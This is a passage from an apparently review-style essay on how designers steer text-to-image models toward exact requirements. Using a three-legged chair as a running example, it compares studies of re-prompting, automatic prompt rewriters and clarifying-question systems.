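The last detail is hard to get right partly because correcting it can spoil something else. In *IdeaBlocks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) asked seven people with design experience to create a mascot for their company or university department. The software asked participants what they intended before each generation, then whether the results matched and, if not, why. The researchers analysed the resulting 158 records for themes but did not give a success rate. Participants repeatedly complained that a prompt describes everything at once, so changing the style could also alter the subject or composition.

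The mascot study used models from 2022 and 2023, including Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 2, so the complaint could be out of date. But one of the professionals who tried reComposer made the same complaint about chat interfaces, where asking the model to "zoom in" could "completely change the layout". In the chair example, asking the model to remove the fourth leg might bring back the second armrest.

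Product designers may have an extra difficulty because they often want images of things that don't exist yet. *SketchConcept* (2025) tested a sketch-based design tool with mechanical engineering undergraduates. The students rated it 4.1 out of 5 for how easily they could modify single components, but only 3.0 for generating satisfactory images. Their most common complaint was that it failed when the design was very complex or had no close counterpart in reality. This fits the evidence that image models default to the usual version of an object.

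### When an inexact picture is good enough

Designers sometimes like an image that misses a requirement. One participant in the invitation study asked for a doodle, got a different style from the one he had imagined, and liked it so much that he looked for more like it. An architecture student found it "nice when artificial intelligence cares little about what you wrote", because it left room to find other meanings in the picture. Others in that study wanted more predictable results so they could focus on their own vision.

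People's requirements seem to depend on how far along they are in a project. *I Can Embrace and Avoid Vagueness Myself* (2024), which began with interviews with six fashion professionals, treats vagueness as something for designers to balance during a project, not simply remove. Choi and colleagues found that people exploring ideas had three things in mind: which property to vary, where to start from and how far to stray. A furniture designer at that stage might want to see ten kinds of back for the same chair. A model that returned ten correct copies of one back would match the prompt without giving the designer the variety they wanted.

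Choi and colleagues built their tool, IdeaBlocks, around those three choices and tested it with 12 designers. They also built a baseline for comparison, which used the same image model, DALL-E 3, with an ordinary prompt box and access to ChatGPT. In 20-minute sessions, the designers explored 2.13 times as many images with IdeaBlocks as with the baseline, and the images were 12.5 per cent more varied. When asked whether the results were worth the effort, the designers gave IdeaBlocks 5.21 out of 7 and the baseline 5.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

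Even people with strict requirements left some things open. An engineer making a figure for a presentation gave firm answers to reComposer's questions about the audience but let the model choose the colours, saying that colour was not a strong point. Such a user doesn't need a picture that scores perfectly on every detail, as long as the errors are in details the user doesn't care about.

### How the measures compare

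These studies all report some form of satisfaction, but they measure different things. A chair with four legs instead of three could do well on any of the four main measures:

| Measure | Judge | How the four-legged chair could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the whole image | The user | The user likes it, or has forgotten about the legs |
| Rating for each feature | The user | The number of legs is not on the user's list |
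| Fit to the brief | Outside experts | The chair suits the brief in general |
| Support for creativity | The user | The session was enjoyable and produced new ideas |

Questions about creativity are the least useful for finding out whether an image meets exact requirements. Paananen and colleagues used the Creativity Support Index, a standard questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work. The three image generators scored between 70.9 and 75.2 out of 100, even though the floor plans went wrong in the same sessions. Enjoyment scored highest of the six factors. Wen and colleagues asked more directly whether people were disappointed with how the system had interpreted their input, but this also measures their opinion of the session, not whether the picture matched what they asked for.

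Users and experts can also disagree about the same work. Participants in the invitation study rated their designs as more creative when they had the image generator (3.6 out of 5, against 3.0 with image search alone). Two professional designers, who didn't know which tool had produced which invitation, found no significant difference in creativity, completeness or fit to the brief. The tool may have made people feel more creative without improving the result, or the study may have missed an improvement because it had only two judges and a small set of invitations.

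Experiments in which people try to reproduce a given picture keep the goal fixed, but they also remove the designer's own idea. Another solution is to make judges look for errors before they rate an image. In *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Neural Generative Models for Design Generation* (2023), which compared a new system with Stable Diffusion, raters first ticked every missing object and every constraint that the image broke. They then rated how well the image met the specification, and they rated its looks separately. A judge who has just marked "three legs" as broken is less likely to let attractive oak grain raise the specification rating.

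*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) applies a stricter version of this to whole design projects. A factual constraint counts as met only if every image or file it applies to meets it. Design quality is scored separately, and designers also choose between two systems' work without knowing which system made which. The wording of any lettering must match exactly, including capitals, but spaces and dashes don't matter, so "No.7" on the top rail of the chair would pass and "NO. 7" would fail.

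Such checks suit the chair brief, whose eight requirements are all visible, but they suit other briefs less well. *Prompting for products* (2024), a study of product design with Stable Diffusion, gives the example of a mug that should be "ergonomic, sleek, and modern". It is unclear how the model translates those words into a shape, and two designers could disagree about whether the same mug meets any of them.

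## Does revising the prompt bring the image closer to the goal?

When an image doesn't match the specification, the easiest response is re-prompting: changing the prompt and generating again. In experiments where people tried to recreate a given image, re-prompting helped on average. But many revisions made the image worse, and a good part of the gain came from having several images to choose from. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these experiments.

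### What people do after a miss

Midjourney's public chat server holds a large record of users revising their prompts. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from a newcomers' channel over five weeks in early 2023 and kept 169,620 of them. They used the number of words shared by consecutive prompts to group them into threads, each a series of attempts at one scene.

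Most users hardly revised their prompts. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 0.6 per cent of threads had ten or more. Midjourney returned four small pictures for each prompt, and users could ask for a larger version of one they liked. On average, they did so for only 0.4 prompts per thread, so in at least 60 per cent of threads the user never enlarged a picture. Some of those users were probably just playing, but others must have given up.

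In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer and their sentences more complex as users revised them. Repeated words took up a growing share of the text, and so did what Don-Yehiya and colleagues call "magic words", popular terms such as "8K", "beautiful" and "highly detailed" that add little information about the scene.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think users add details they notice they left out, and also drift towards wording that the model handles well. For the chair, adding "brass feet" would be the first kind of revision and adding "highly detailed" the second. Wagner and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Midjourney study, interpret magic words as a way to narrow the translation gap between ordinary English and pictures.

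The logs are weak evidence that longer prompts or more magic words make images more accurate. Prompts that led to an enlarged picture averaged 16.7 words and 10.9 per cent magic words, compared with 14.8 words and 9.6 per cent for the rest. Enlarging a picture suggests that the user liked it, but doesn't show that every detail was right.

The study also found that short prompts tended to get longer and long ones shorter, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues take as a sign that users converge on a good length. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because a thread that happens to start with an unusually short prompt is likely to end with a longer one.

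Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users may repeat a word to make the model give it more weight. Repetition can also help simply by making the prompt longer, as it did for the generator trained only on long captions.

Many people borrow wording from others. In *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts*, Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko interviewed 19 Midjourney users and found that some worked alone, while others built on existing prompts, wrote prompts together or tried to influence the community. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes templates with slots that other people fill with their own words. A template for furniture photographs could give the designer good wording for the lighting and background, but it probably wouldn't help with a single armrest.

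Newer research suggests that trial and error is still common. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists about how they prefer to learn image tools. Third-party tutorials ranked first, and experimenting on their own was a close second. One man who made posters for his coffee shop described his method as "all try and fail".

Some programs have a second box, the negative prompt, for things to leave out. In Stable Diffusion, this text replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. If $N$ stands for its vectors, the prediction becomes

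$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, N) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, N)\big]$$

With $w$ above 1, each step moves towards the prompt and away from the exclusions, so the user doesn't have to name the unwanted armrest in the main prompt. But typing "armrest" in the exclusions box might remove both of the chair's armrests. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) describes an online game in which players typed an average of 20 words in the main box and only two in the exclusions box.

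The designer can also keep the prompt and try a new seed, which works only if the model sometimes gets the detail right. Finally, people settle for an image that falls short of their goal. In Freaky Trigger's *norman fucking rockwell my adventure in ai art* (2023), a blog post about using Midjourney, the writer admits that choosing among the pictures involved "a large element of self-deception", because they had to persuade themselves that the result was close to the original idea. Users whose threads end in the Midjourney logs may therefore have stopped without getting what they wanted.

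Choosing between these responses is hard because the user often can't tell what went wrong. Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, interviewed 19 users of an image generator about how they write, judge and refine prompts. The users had trouble getting the system to follow their intentions and learning how to write prompts.

### Five attempts at a picture the model has already made

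Logs don't record what the user was aiming for, so several research groups have given people a target picture to recreate. Vafa and colleagues did this in their work on steerability, using targets that the same model had made.

To make each target image, researchers gave one of ten models a random caption from a public data set. They then showed the image to a participant, who had five attempts to recreate it and saw each result before writing the next prompt. The 277 participants made 2,770 attempts at 554 targets. Other people then compared the attempts with the targets.

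If these raters had wanted the target image, they would have been dissatisfied with 60 per cent of the attempts. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 per cent and "very satisfied" with 10 per cent. In 62 per cent of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first. The figure would be 50 per cent if revising made no difference, so there was some progress. But in more than a third of cases, four rounds of revision did not produce a closer image.

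Results for individual models ranged from 51 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74 per cent for Photon Flash. Each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so the exact order of the models doesn't mean much.

People seem to have got better at describing the target, but the pictures may not have improved as much. The prompt described the target better than the resulting picture did in 54 per cent of first attempts and 62 per cent of fifth attempts. The designer's fifth prompt might describe the chair more accurately, with "exactly three legs, one at the front and two at the back", but the model may still draw four.

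Vafa and colleagues also compared each person's first attempt with the best of their five. The best scored 23 per cent higher on DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Some gain would be expected even if people learned nothing, because the best attempt can never be worse than the first, and by chance alone it would be one of the later four 80 per cent of the time.

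To see how much of the gain required learning, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model, only the first prompt from each of 100 of these sequences. GPT-4o wrote variations without seeing the target or any of the pictures. The researchers generated a picture from each variation and kept the best score. Four variations, matching the four revisions that people had made, achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement, and twenty achieved 87 per cent.

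The blind rewrites were not purely random, because the instruction asked for "more detailed" descriptions, and extra detail might help by itself. The result still suggests that much of what looks like skill at revising comes from trying several versions and keeping the best. A designer could do the same by asking a language model for twenty versions of the prompt and looking through the resulting pictures for a chair with three legs. Newer systems, such as the one in *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), show each picture to a language model before it revises the prompt.

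In a further test, participants could choose a seed as well as a prompt, so they could keep a seed that seemed to suit the target. Their average similarity scores did not change significantly. Stable Diffusion has more than four billion seeds, and nobody knew which one had produced the target.

When Vafa and colleagues instead restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to the seed that had produced the target image, people got closer to it. But a model with only one seed can make far fewer pictures, and this one was less able to match pictures from other models.

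### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting

Vafa and colleagues then tested a method in which people wrote only the first prompt. In each round after that, the system suggested two variations of the current picture, made by adding small random changes to the starting noise and the text vectors. The person picked one of them or kept the current one.

A more advanced version varied the size of the changes depending on the round and whether the person had accepted the last suggestion. The researchers tuned this version with simulated users who always picked the image closest to the target. They compared both versions with ordinary re-prompting in a study of 500 people using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some targets came from general captions, and others were abstract tile patterns that are hard to describe.

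| Method | General pictures: average gain | General pictures: last closer than first | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing pictures | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing pictures, tuned system | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The tuned system's average gain was more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts. Part of this advantage probably comes from letting people keep the current picture if they disliked both suggestions, whereas people who rewrote prompts could end up with a last picture worse than their first. A fairer comparison would let the people who rewrote prompts submit their favourite attempt. The study also used DreamSim both to train the simulated users and to measure the result.

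People seem willing to refine a design by choosing between pictures. When Wen and colleagues offered visual questions, choosing an answer made up 54 per cent of the actions they recorded, and editing the written requirements made up 13 per cent. But choosing can only help with a requirement if one of the pictures meets it. If every suggested chair has four legs, a designer who needs something other than four legs can't get the right chair by choosing the one with the best back and cushion.

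### Repeated attempts with a fixed seed

In two other studies, the seed stayed the same from one attempt to the next, so changes in the picture came from changes in the prompt.

In ArtWhisperer, the game with a second box for things to exclude, players made 51,026 attempts to match 191 target pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 between March and May 2023. After each attempt, they saw the new picture and a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the target. To make sure the task was feasible, Vodrahalli and Zou had tried 50 seeds for each target and chosen the one that produced the closest picture.

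Revisions raised the score 48.6 per cent of the time, left it about the same 10.2 per cent of the time, and lowered it the remaining 41 per cent or so. Among revisions that changed the score noticeably, 54 per cent raised it.

Even so, the average score rose from 51.9 for the first prompt to 70.3 for the last, which the paper treats as the player's best. Both results can be true because a player can discard a bad revision and continue from a good one. Players could also stop when they liked, and those who reached a high score had less reason to go on.

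Players mostly made small changes to their first prompt, even when it had scored badly. But high-scoring players described the same picture in quite different ways. So when the first prompt fails, it might be worth starting again in new words, although the game did not test this.

The number of attempts players needed also depended on the target picture. Vodrahalli and Zou estimated how many attempts a typical player would need to score above 80. They sorted scores into five bands, counted how often players moved between them, and used those counts to simulate many games. Pictures of cities, nature and famous landmarks took the fewest attempts, while fantasy and AI-generated art took the most. The researchers suggest that the model had seen more real photographs in training and that many players didn't know the names of the artists and styles behind the fantasy pictures.

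GPT-4 also played the game. When it received its earlier pictures and scores, its results kept improving for about 15 rounds, and it used the feedback better than people did, even after accounting for its stronger first prompts. The pictures and scores therefore contained useful information that human players didn't fully use.

The second study was smaller and found steadier progress. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to recreate ten pictures each, with ten attempts per picture. The pictures showed astronauts, cats, robots and people, and were made with Stable Diffusion 3. The students used the same model and each picture's original seed, so a perfect prompt would have reproduced the picture exactly.

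The images' similarity to the goal rose by 0.053 on average between the first attempt and the tenth. Trinh and colleagues conclude that progress levelled off after about six attempts, because scores from the seventh attempt onwards did not differ significantly from those on the tenth. The levelling off is less clear in their estimates, where about a third of the total gain came between the seventh attempt and the tenth. Showing students a similarity score made no reliable difference.

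The students also ranked their own pictures. In the 150 rankings analysed, they put the ninth or tenth attempt first 65 times, whereas chance would give 30. They chose the tenth attempt 44 times. This is better evidence of learning than a high best score, because luck would spread the top pictures evenly across the ten attempts. But the students knew which pictures came last and how much work had gone into them, so they may have favoured the later ones.

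### Prompts written for a better model

People also change how they write prompts when a model improves. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this matters. In December 2023, they randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote every prompt. The analysis covers 1,893 people who each tried at least ten times to match one of 15 pictures. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of $4 for taking part.

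To reduce the role of luck, the researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on a CLIP-based measure. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added detail.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. If $Q(m, p)$ is the average similarity when model $m$ draws from the prompts $p$, the advantage splits into two parts:

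$$\underbrace{Q(D_3, p_2) - Q(D_2, p_2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(D_3, p_3) - Q(D_3, p_2)}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

Here $D_2$ and $D_3$ are DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts that people wrote while using them. The better model accounted for 0.0084 (51 per cent) of the advantage, and the prompts for 0.0079 (48 per cent). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. A longer description of white piping won't improve the image if the model can't draw the piping however the designer describes it.

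The whole advantage was only 0.19 standard deviations, so about half of it is a small effect. The one-half estimate also comes from comparing prompts from two groups of people, one of which had the better model from the start, so it doesn't measure how much one person's tenth prompt improves on their first.

GPT-4's secret rewriting of the prompts cut DALL-E 3's advantage by 58 per cent. GPT-4 had no access to the target image, and it often added details or changed the wording in ways that made the picture less like the target.

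In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same three systems and a more open task. The analysis covers 1,857 people who designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a brewery logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model compared the logos in pairs and chose the one in each pair that better met the brief.

This time the better model accounted for 93 per cent of the advantage and the changed prompts for only 7 per cent, a share that could have been due to chance. Automatic rewriting no longer clearly reduced quality, and its estimated effect was an increase of 3.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −5.6 to 12.1 per cent).

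The logo results depend on a language model's judgment, and human raters often disagreed with each other about the same logos. The contrast still makes sense, because an invented detail is an error when the target is fixed but does little damage, and may even help, when many designs would satisfy the client. The chair brief is closer to a fixed target for its eight requirements, and more open for the room and the lighting.

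### Why the results differ

The four studies agree more than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different things under different conditions:

| Study | Seed | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | New for each attempt | Fifth picture and first | Fifth closer 62% of the time |
| Vodrahalli and Zou | Fixed, chosen to suit the target | Each picture and the one before | Score rose 48.6% of the time |
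| Trinh and colleagues | Fixed, the same as the target's | All ten pictures | Best picture among the last two in 43% of rankings |
| Jahani and colleagues | Results averaged over ten pictures per prompt | Prompts written for two models | Prompts gave 48% of the newer model's advantage |

Random variation between pictures explains part of the difference. Suppose that a person's fifth prompt really is better than the first by an amount $g$, but each picture's score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

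$$P(\text{fifth closer}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A result of 62 per cent corresponds to a real improvement of about $0.43\sigma$. Averaging ten pictures from each prompt would divide $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{10}$, and the same improvement would then show up 83 per cent of the time. This assumes that everyone improves equally, which is unrealistic, but it shows how a modest gain can look unreliable or convincing depending on how many pictures the researchers generate. A designer who makes one picture per prompt is in the first situation and may wrongly abandon a better prompt after an unlucky result.

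The choice of target also matters. A target made with the same model and seed, as in Trinh's study, is the easiest to match. The layout may be roughly right from the start, and each change in wording has a visible effect. Jahani and colleagues took their targets from stock image sites, so the models may not have been able to reproduce some of them. The chair is more like the stock images, because the designer doesn't know whether any seed will produce it.

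Users who revise a prompt several times may get a better image by keeping the best attempt or by learning to write better prompts. Either can help a designer who needs one good picture. Only learning helps with the next picture, because the designer can reuse what they know about what the model responds to, at least until the model changes.

These experiments all measured overall resemblance and did not check exact requirements one by one. A revised image can match the target better in colour, lighting and composition and still have the wrong number of legs. CLIP, which supplied the scores in two of the studies, is also poor at counting. The results therefore show how much re-prompting improves general likeness, and the gain for a count or a single armrest could be smaller.

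No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with a model from 2026. Revision may be more worthwhile now, because current models follow detailed prompts more closely, and DALL-E 3 could already use extra detail that DALL-E 2 couldn't. But first attempts have also improved, so there is less to correct. The models in Jahani's experiments generated a new image from every prompt, whereas users of current chat products can ask for changes to an existing image.

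## Do prompt rewriters and clarifying questions help?

Designers can have a language model reword their prompts. Some systems rewrite the prompt without consulting the designer, while others first ask for missing details, such as what the feet should look like. Rewriting helps most when the prompt already contains the necessary details but in a form the image model can't use. Questions can bring out requirements the designer never wrote down, though the image model may still fail to draw them.

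Wagner and colleagues' chain of information explains the difference. Let $Y$ be the image the user wants, $U$ the prompt and $U'$ the rewritten prompt. If the rewriter has only $U$ to work from, then

$$I(Y;U') \le I(Y;U)$$

Rewriting therefore can't add information about what this particular user wants. It can only fill gaps with guesses based on general knowledge. An answer from the user, $A$, can add information:

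$$I(Y;U,A) \ge I(Y;U)$$

If the designer forgot to type "brass feet", a rewriter might happen to guess brass, but a question could settle the matter.

### Rewriting without asking

A rewriter is usually a language model that receives the user's prompt and fixed instructions. The instructions in *Lens* require it to keep every object, attribute and relationship the user stated. It may add "reasonable visual details" that fit the description, but no important new objects. It should leave an already detailed prompt almost unchanged, and it must not ask questions.

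Such a rewriter might turn "an oak chair with a blue cushion" into "a solid oak dining chair with four tapered legs and a navy linen cushion, in soft afternoon light". The four legs and the navy are wrong for this designer, although neither breaks the rules. The image model would have had to choose a number of legs and a shade of blue anyway. Rewriting puts those choices in the text, where the designer could correct them if the product displayed the new prompt.

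Longer prompts can also suit the image model better because they match the style of its training captions, as they did for the generator that Zeng and colleagues trained only on long captions. This gain doesn't require any knowledge of the user.

Rewriters can also make a prompt worse. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image system, says that many of them write too much and invent details that drift from the user's intent. It argues that a rewriter should translate the prompt rather than enhance it, and should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone. This is a sensible goal, but to meet it the rewriter has to detect when its additions are unwelcome.

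Rewriters are especially likely to alter unusual requests. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that revises prompts over several rounds, found that a language model may treat a fantastical request as illogical and propose a "fix" that changes what the user asked for. These changes can accumulate, so the system checks revisions against the original prompt. A rewriter that treated "three legs" as a mistake could change it to "four legs" before the prompt reached the image model.

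Checks on rewritten prompts can miss lost details. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) checks for changes to style, objects, attributes, counts and relations. A rewrite fails if it contradicts a count, but it can leave out the number word as long as it keeps the objects and doesn't imply another number. A rewriter could therefore change "three legs" to "slender legs" and pass, and the image model would probably draw four.

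In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) generate an image from the original prompt and give both to a language model, which expands the prompt. They use the results to train a smaller rewriter, and report that its prompts stay closer to the user's intent than those of competing methods. But a rewriter can't get from the image a preference that the designer left out of the prompt, such as brass feet instead of wooden ones.

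Automatic rewriting became a research topic soon after image generators became popular. Wen and colleagues trace it to systems such as Promptist and BeautifulPrompt, both from 2023, which learned from curated prompts and automatic feedback on the resulting images. These systems aimed for attractive pictures as well as prompt adherence. Other tools of the period left the choice to the user. Promptify suggested subjects and styles and grouped similar images, PromptMagician recommended keywords, and PromptCharm showed how much attention each word received. Users still had to compare the suggestions and work out which suited their idea.

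### When a rewriter doubles the score

The best evidence for rewriting with a current image model comes from GenOlympiad, the benchmark of prompts that image models usually fail. Hu and colleagues kept GPT-Image-2.5 and the judge the same and changed only the source of the final prompt. The two rewriters were PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model given a fixed instruction. According to *Generation Navigator* (2026), PromptEnhancer's developers trained it to reason step by step before expanding a prompt, and rewarded it when the resulting image matched the text.

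The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol, higher than any image model achieved without a rewriter. It was 15.1 with PromptEnhancer. The table gives the strict scores for each ability. Its first column gives both runs without a rewriter, to show how much the scores vary by chance.

| Ability | No rewriter, two runs | PromptEnhancer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5, 10.4 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
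| Text fidelity | 30.4, 25.6 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8, 9.9 | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1, 10.8 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2, 12.7 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| World knowledge | 6.8, 11.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0, 18.4 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5, 13.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4, 16.5 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

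The biggest gain was in latent computation, which includes the prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can find a solution, such as sixteen sixes and seven fives, and write it into the prompt. The image model still has to draw the right number of dice, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic.

Another prompt describes a football ground with a results board. The Swifts drew 1–1 with the Otters, and the Otters beat the Badgers 2–0. By an odd tradition, the captain of the bottom club celebrates while the substitutes of the top club hold their heads in their hands. The prompt doesn't identify the top or bottom club. A rewriter can calculate that the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none, and specify a celebrating captain in the Badgers' purple and dejected substitutes in the Otters' green.

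Text fidelity improved for a similar reason. If a prompt asks for twelve lines of verse that all end in "-ation", the rewriter can write the verse, so the image model only has to draw the letters.

Hu and colleagues knew that prompt rewriting could defeat their benchmark, so they told the AI agent that proposed tasks to avoid any whose final picture could be described in words. A language model could compute the answer to such a task and simplify the prompt. The latent computation score suggests that the benchmark still contains many of these tasks.

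Spatial tasks are harder to simplify this way. A drawing in three-point perspective needs dozens of edges to run towards the correct vanishing points. A rewriter can explain the rule, but the image model still has to place every edge. Hu and colleagues describe the gain as very limited, although the strict score fell. The relaxed score hardly changed (34.6 before and 34.3 after), so the fall in the strict score may be mostly chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol drew the pictures itself by writing code, it scored 28.2 on the same ability. It could apparently work out more of the geometry than it could convey to an image model in a prompt.

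The test doesn't show exactly why GPT-5.6 Sol beat PromptEnhancer, because the two had different instructions as well as different abilities. But the pattern of gains suggests that problem-solving skill mattered more than skill at writing long descriptions.

The chair brief already includes the numbers, so a rewriter has nothing to calculate. The score for quantity and precision, the closest ability in the table, rose by about 11 points. A good rewriter might help by spelling out the arrangement, for example "one leg at the front and two at the back", but it would still have to guess which side "left" means.

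These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, in which hidden rewriting by GPT-4 worsened the results of people who were copying a target image. But GenOlympiad checks only what the prompt requires, so an image loses no points for a background vase the prompt didn't mention. GPT-4 was also a much weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jahani and colleagues point out that hidden rewriting can also interfere with people's efforts to steer the model. A designer who changes "piping" to "contrast trim" learns little from the next picture if a rewriter has replaced both phrases.

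### Asking the most useful question

Clarifying questions give the system information that rewriting can't. Earlier systems asked them in words. Proactive Agent broke the prompt into objects and attributes and asked about the gaps, while Twin-Co captioned its own image and asked about differences from the user's description. Wen and colleagues designed Adaptive Prompt Elicitation to ask fewer and better questions, and to let people answer by choosing a picture.

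It first lists the features stated in the prompt. For "an oak chair with a blue cushion", it would list an oak frame and a blue cushion. A language model then proposes other features that could matter for this kind of picture, such as the room or the shape of the chair's back.

Next, the system estimates what the user might want for each missing feature by having the language model write several complete specifications that fit the list so far. If 40 per cent of these describe a chair with a slatted back, the system treats that as a 40 per cent chance that the user wants slats.

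The system then scores each possible question. If feature $v$ has options $s_1$ to $s_m$, and $R$ is the current list, the score is

$$\text{score}(v) = -\alpha_v \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(s_i \mid v, R)\,\log p(s_i \mid v, R)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is highest when all the options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The weight $\alpha_v$ is an estimate of how much the feature affects the user's satisfaction with the picture. The best question is therefore about a feature that is both uncertain and important to the user.

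With invented probabilities and weights, and entropy in bits, the chair might produce these scores:

| Feature | Estimated chances | Entropy | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | Slats 40%, spindles 30%, solid panel 20%, ladder 10% | 1.85 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| Shade of blue | Four shades, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Armrests | None 70%, two 29%, one 1% | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Legs | Four 99%, three 1% | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

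The system would ask about the back first and show a chair for each option. It would use the same seed and settings for every picture and change only the words that describe the back. When the designer clicks on the slats, the system would add them to the list and ask about another feature. It would probably ask about the shade of blue soon afterwards, which might prevent the navy cushion.

The legs have the highest weight in the table but the lowest score, because nearly everyone wants four. This method is good at finding features on which people differ, but it can easily miss the one on which a particular user is unusual. The designer can type "three legs" into the list, which stays visible and editable, or choose "Other" if a question offers only chairs with no armrests or two armrests. People chose "Other" for under 5 per cent of their answers.

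When the user asks for a picture, a language model first writes advice on how to prompt the specific image model. It then follows that advice to turn the whole list into a prompt.

Pranav M R and colleagues combine asking and guessing more simply. After each answer, their system checks whether anything that could matter is still unclear and, if so, asks another question. When it stops, it writes a description of 100 to 180 words that must include everything the user stated and fills any important gaps with the most likely choice. If it stopped before asking about the chair's feet, it could wrongly describe them as wooden.

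### How well asking works

Wen and colleagues first tested their method on 59 design tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user and FLUX.1 [schnell] generating the images. On 29 professional tasks from IDEA-Bench, asking questions raised two measures of similarity to the reference images compared with the original prompts: DINOv2 by 30.2 per cent and DreamSim by 12.1 per cent. On the other 30 tasks, which were everyday ones, DreamSim rose only from 0.639 to 0.654.

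The test also included automatic rewriting, which Wen and colleagues say brought minimal improvement overall, though results varied by category. For interior design, the DINOv2 score was 0.36 with the original prompts, 0.62 with rewriting and 0.67 with questions. Rewriting thus achieved most of the gain for interior design, but none for paintings. Perhaps a language model can guess a typical interior more easily than the mood of a painting.

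These measures show overall resemblance. On the professional tasks, VQAScore, which rates how well an image matches a text, differed by no more than 0.004 between methods. The questions seem to have brought the images closer to the reference in style and content without making them much more likely to show everything in the text. A simulated user with a fixed target is also easier to question than a person who is still deciding.

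In the study of 128 people, the main result was a 19.8 per cent increase in perceived alignment. It comes from a questionnaire about how well the system supported people in reaching the image they wanted:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Own prompts | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how to get a good image | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Giving the right input | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Clarifying what they wanted | 3.88 | 4.91 |
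| Imagining other images that fit the goal | 4.81 | 5.59 |

The four ratings add up to 18.23 for people who wrote their own prompts and 21.84 for those who answered questions, an increase of 19.8 per cent. The total can range from 4 to 28, so the difference is 15 per cent of the possible range. The difference was statistically significant for each of the four ratings, but nobody counted how many requirements the images met. Someone could give high ratings because the questions were helpful, even if the final image had a wrong detail.

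People who answered clarifying questions needed an average of 4.88 attempts to get a satisfactory image, compared with 8.06, but they had to answer about ten or eleven questions each. They reported no significant difference in workload and rated 53 per cent of the questions as useful. Some wanted to skip a question or go back.

Clarifying questions do little when the image model fails to follow a stated requirement. One person who wrote their own prompts tried ten times to remove orange stripes from a blue sports car. The final prompt asked for "no stripes of other colors", but the stripes remained. A question about the paint would have added no new information. People who answered questions also reported some errors in colour and small details, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the limits of the image model.

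### Longer briefs for a chair

Some tools help people write fuller prompts by giving them design vocabulary. *DesignWeaver* (Tao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such tool on a task much like the running example. The 52 participants, nearly all beginners at design, received a client's email, some sketches and a mood board, and had about 15 minutes to design a dining chair.

DesignWeaver connects words and pictures because, in interviews, 12 experienced designers said that clients often can't describe what they want and bring photographs or fabric samples instead. It takes three broad topics from the brief, such as aesthetics or sustainability, and offers tags under each. Clicking "minimalist" adds a sentence about a minimalist look to the prompt. Users can also click on a generated chair to see which tags describe it, then reuse them.

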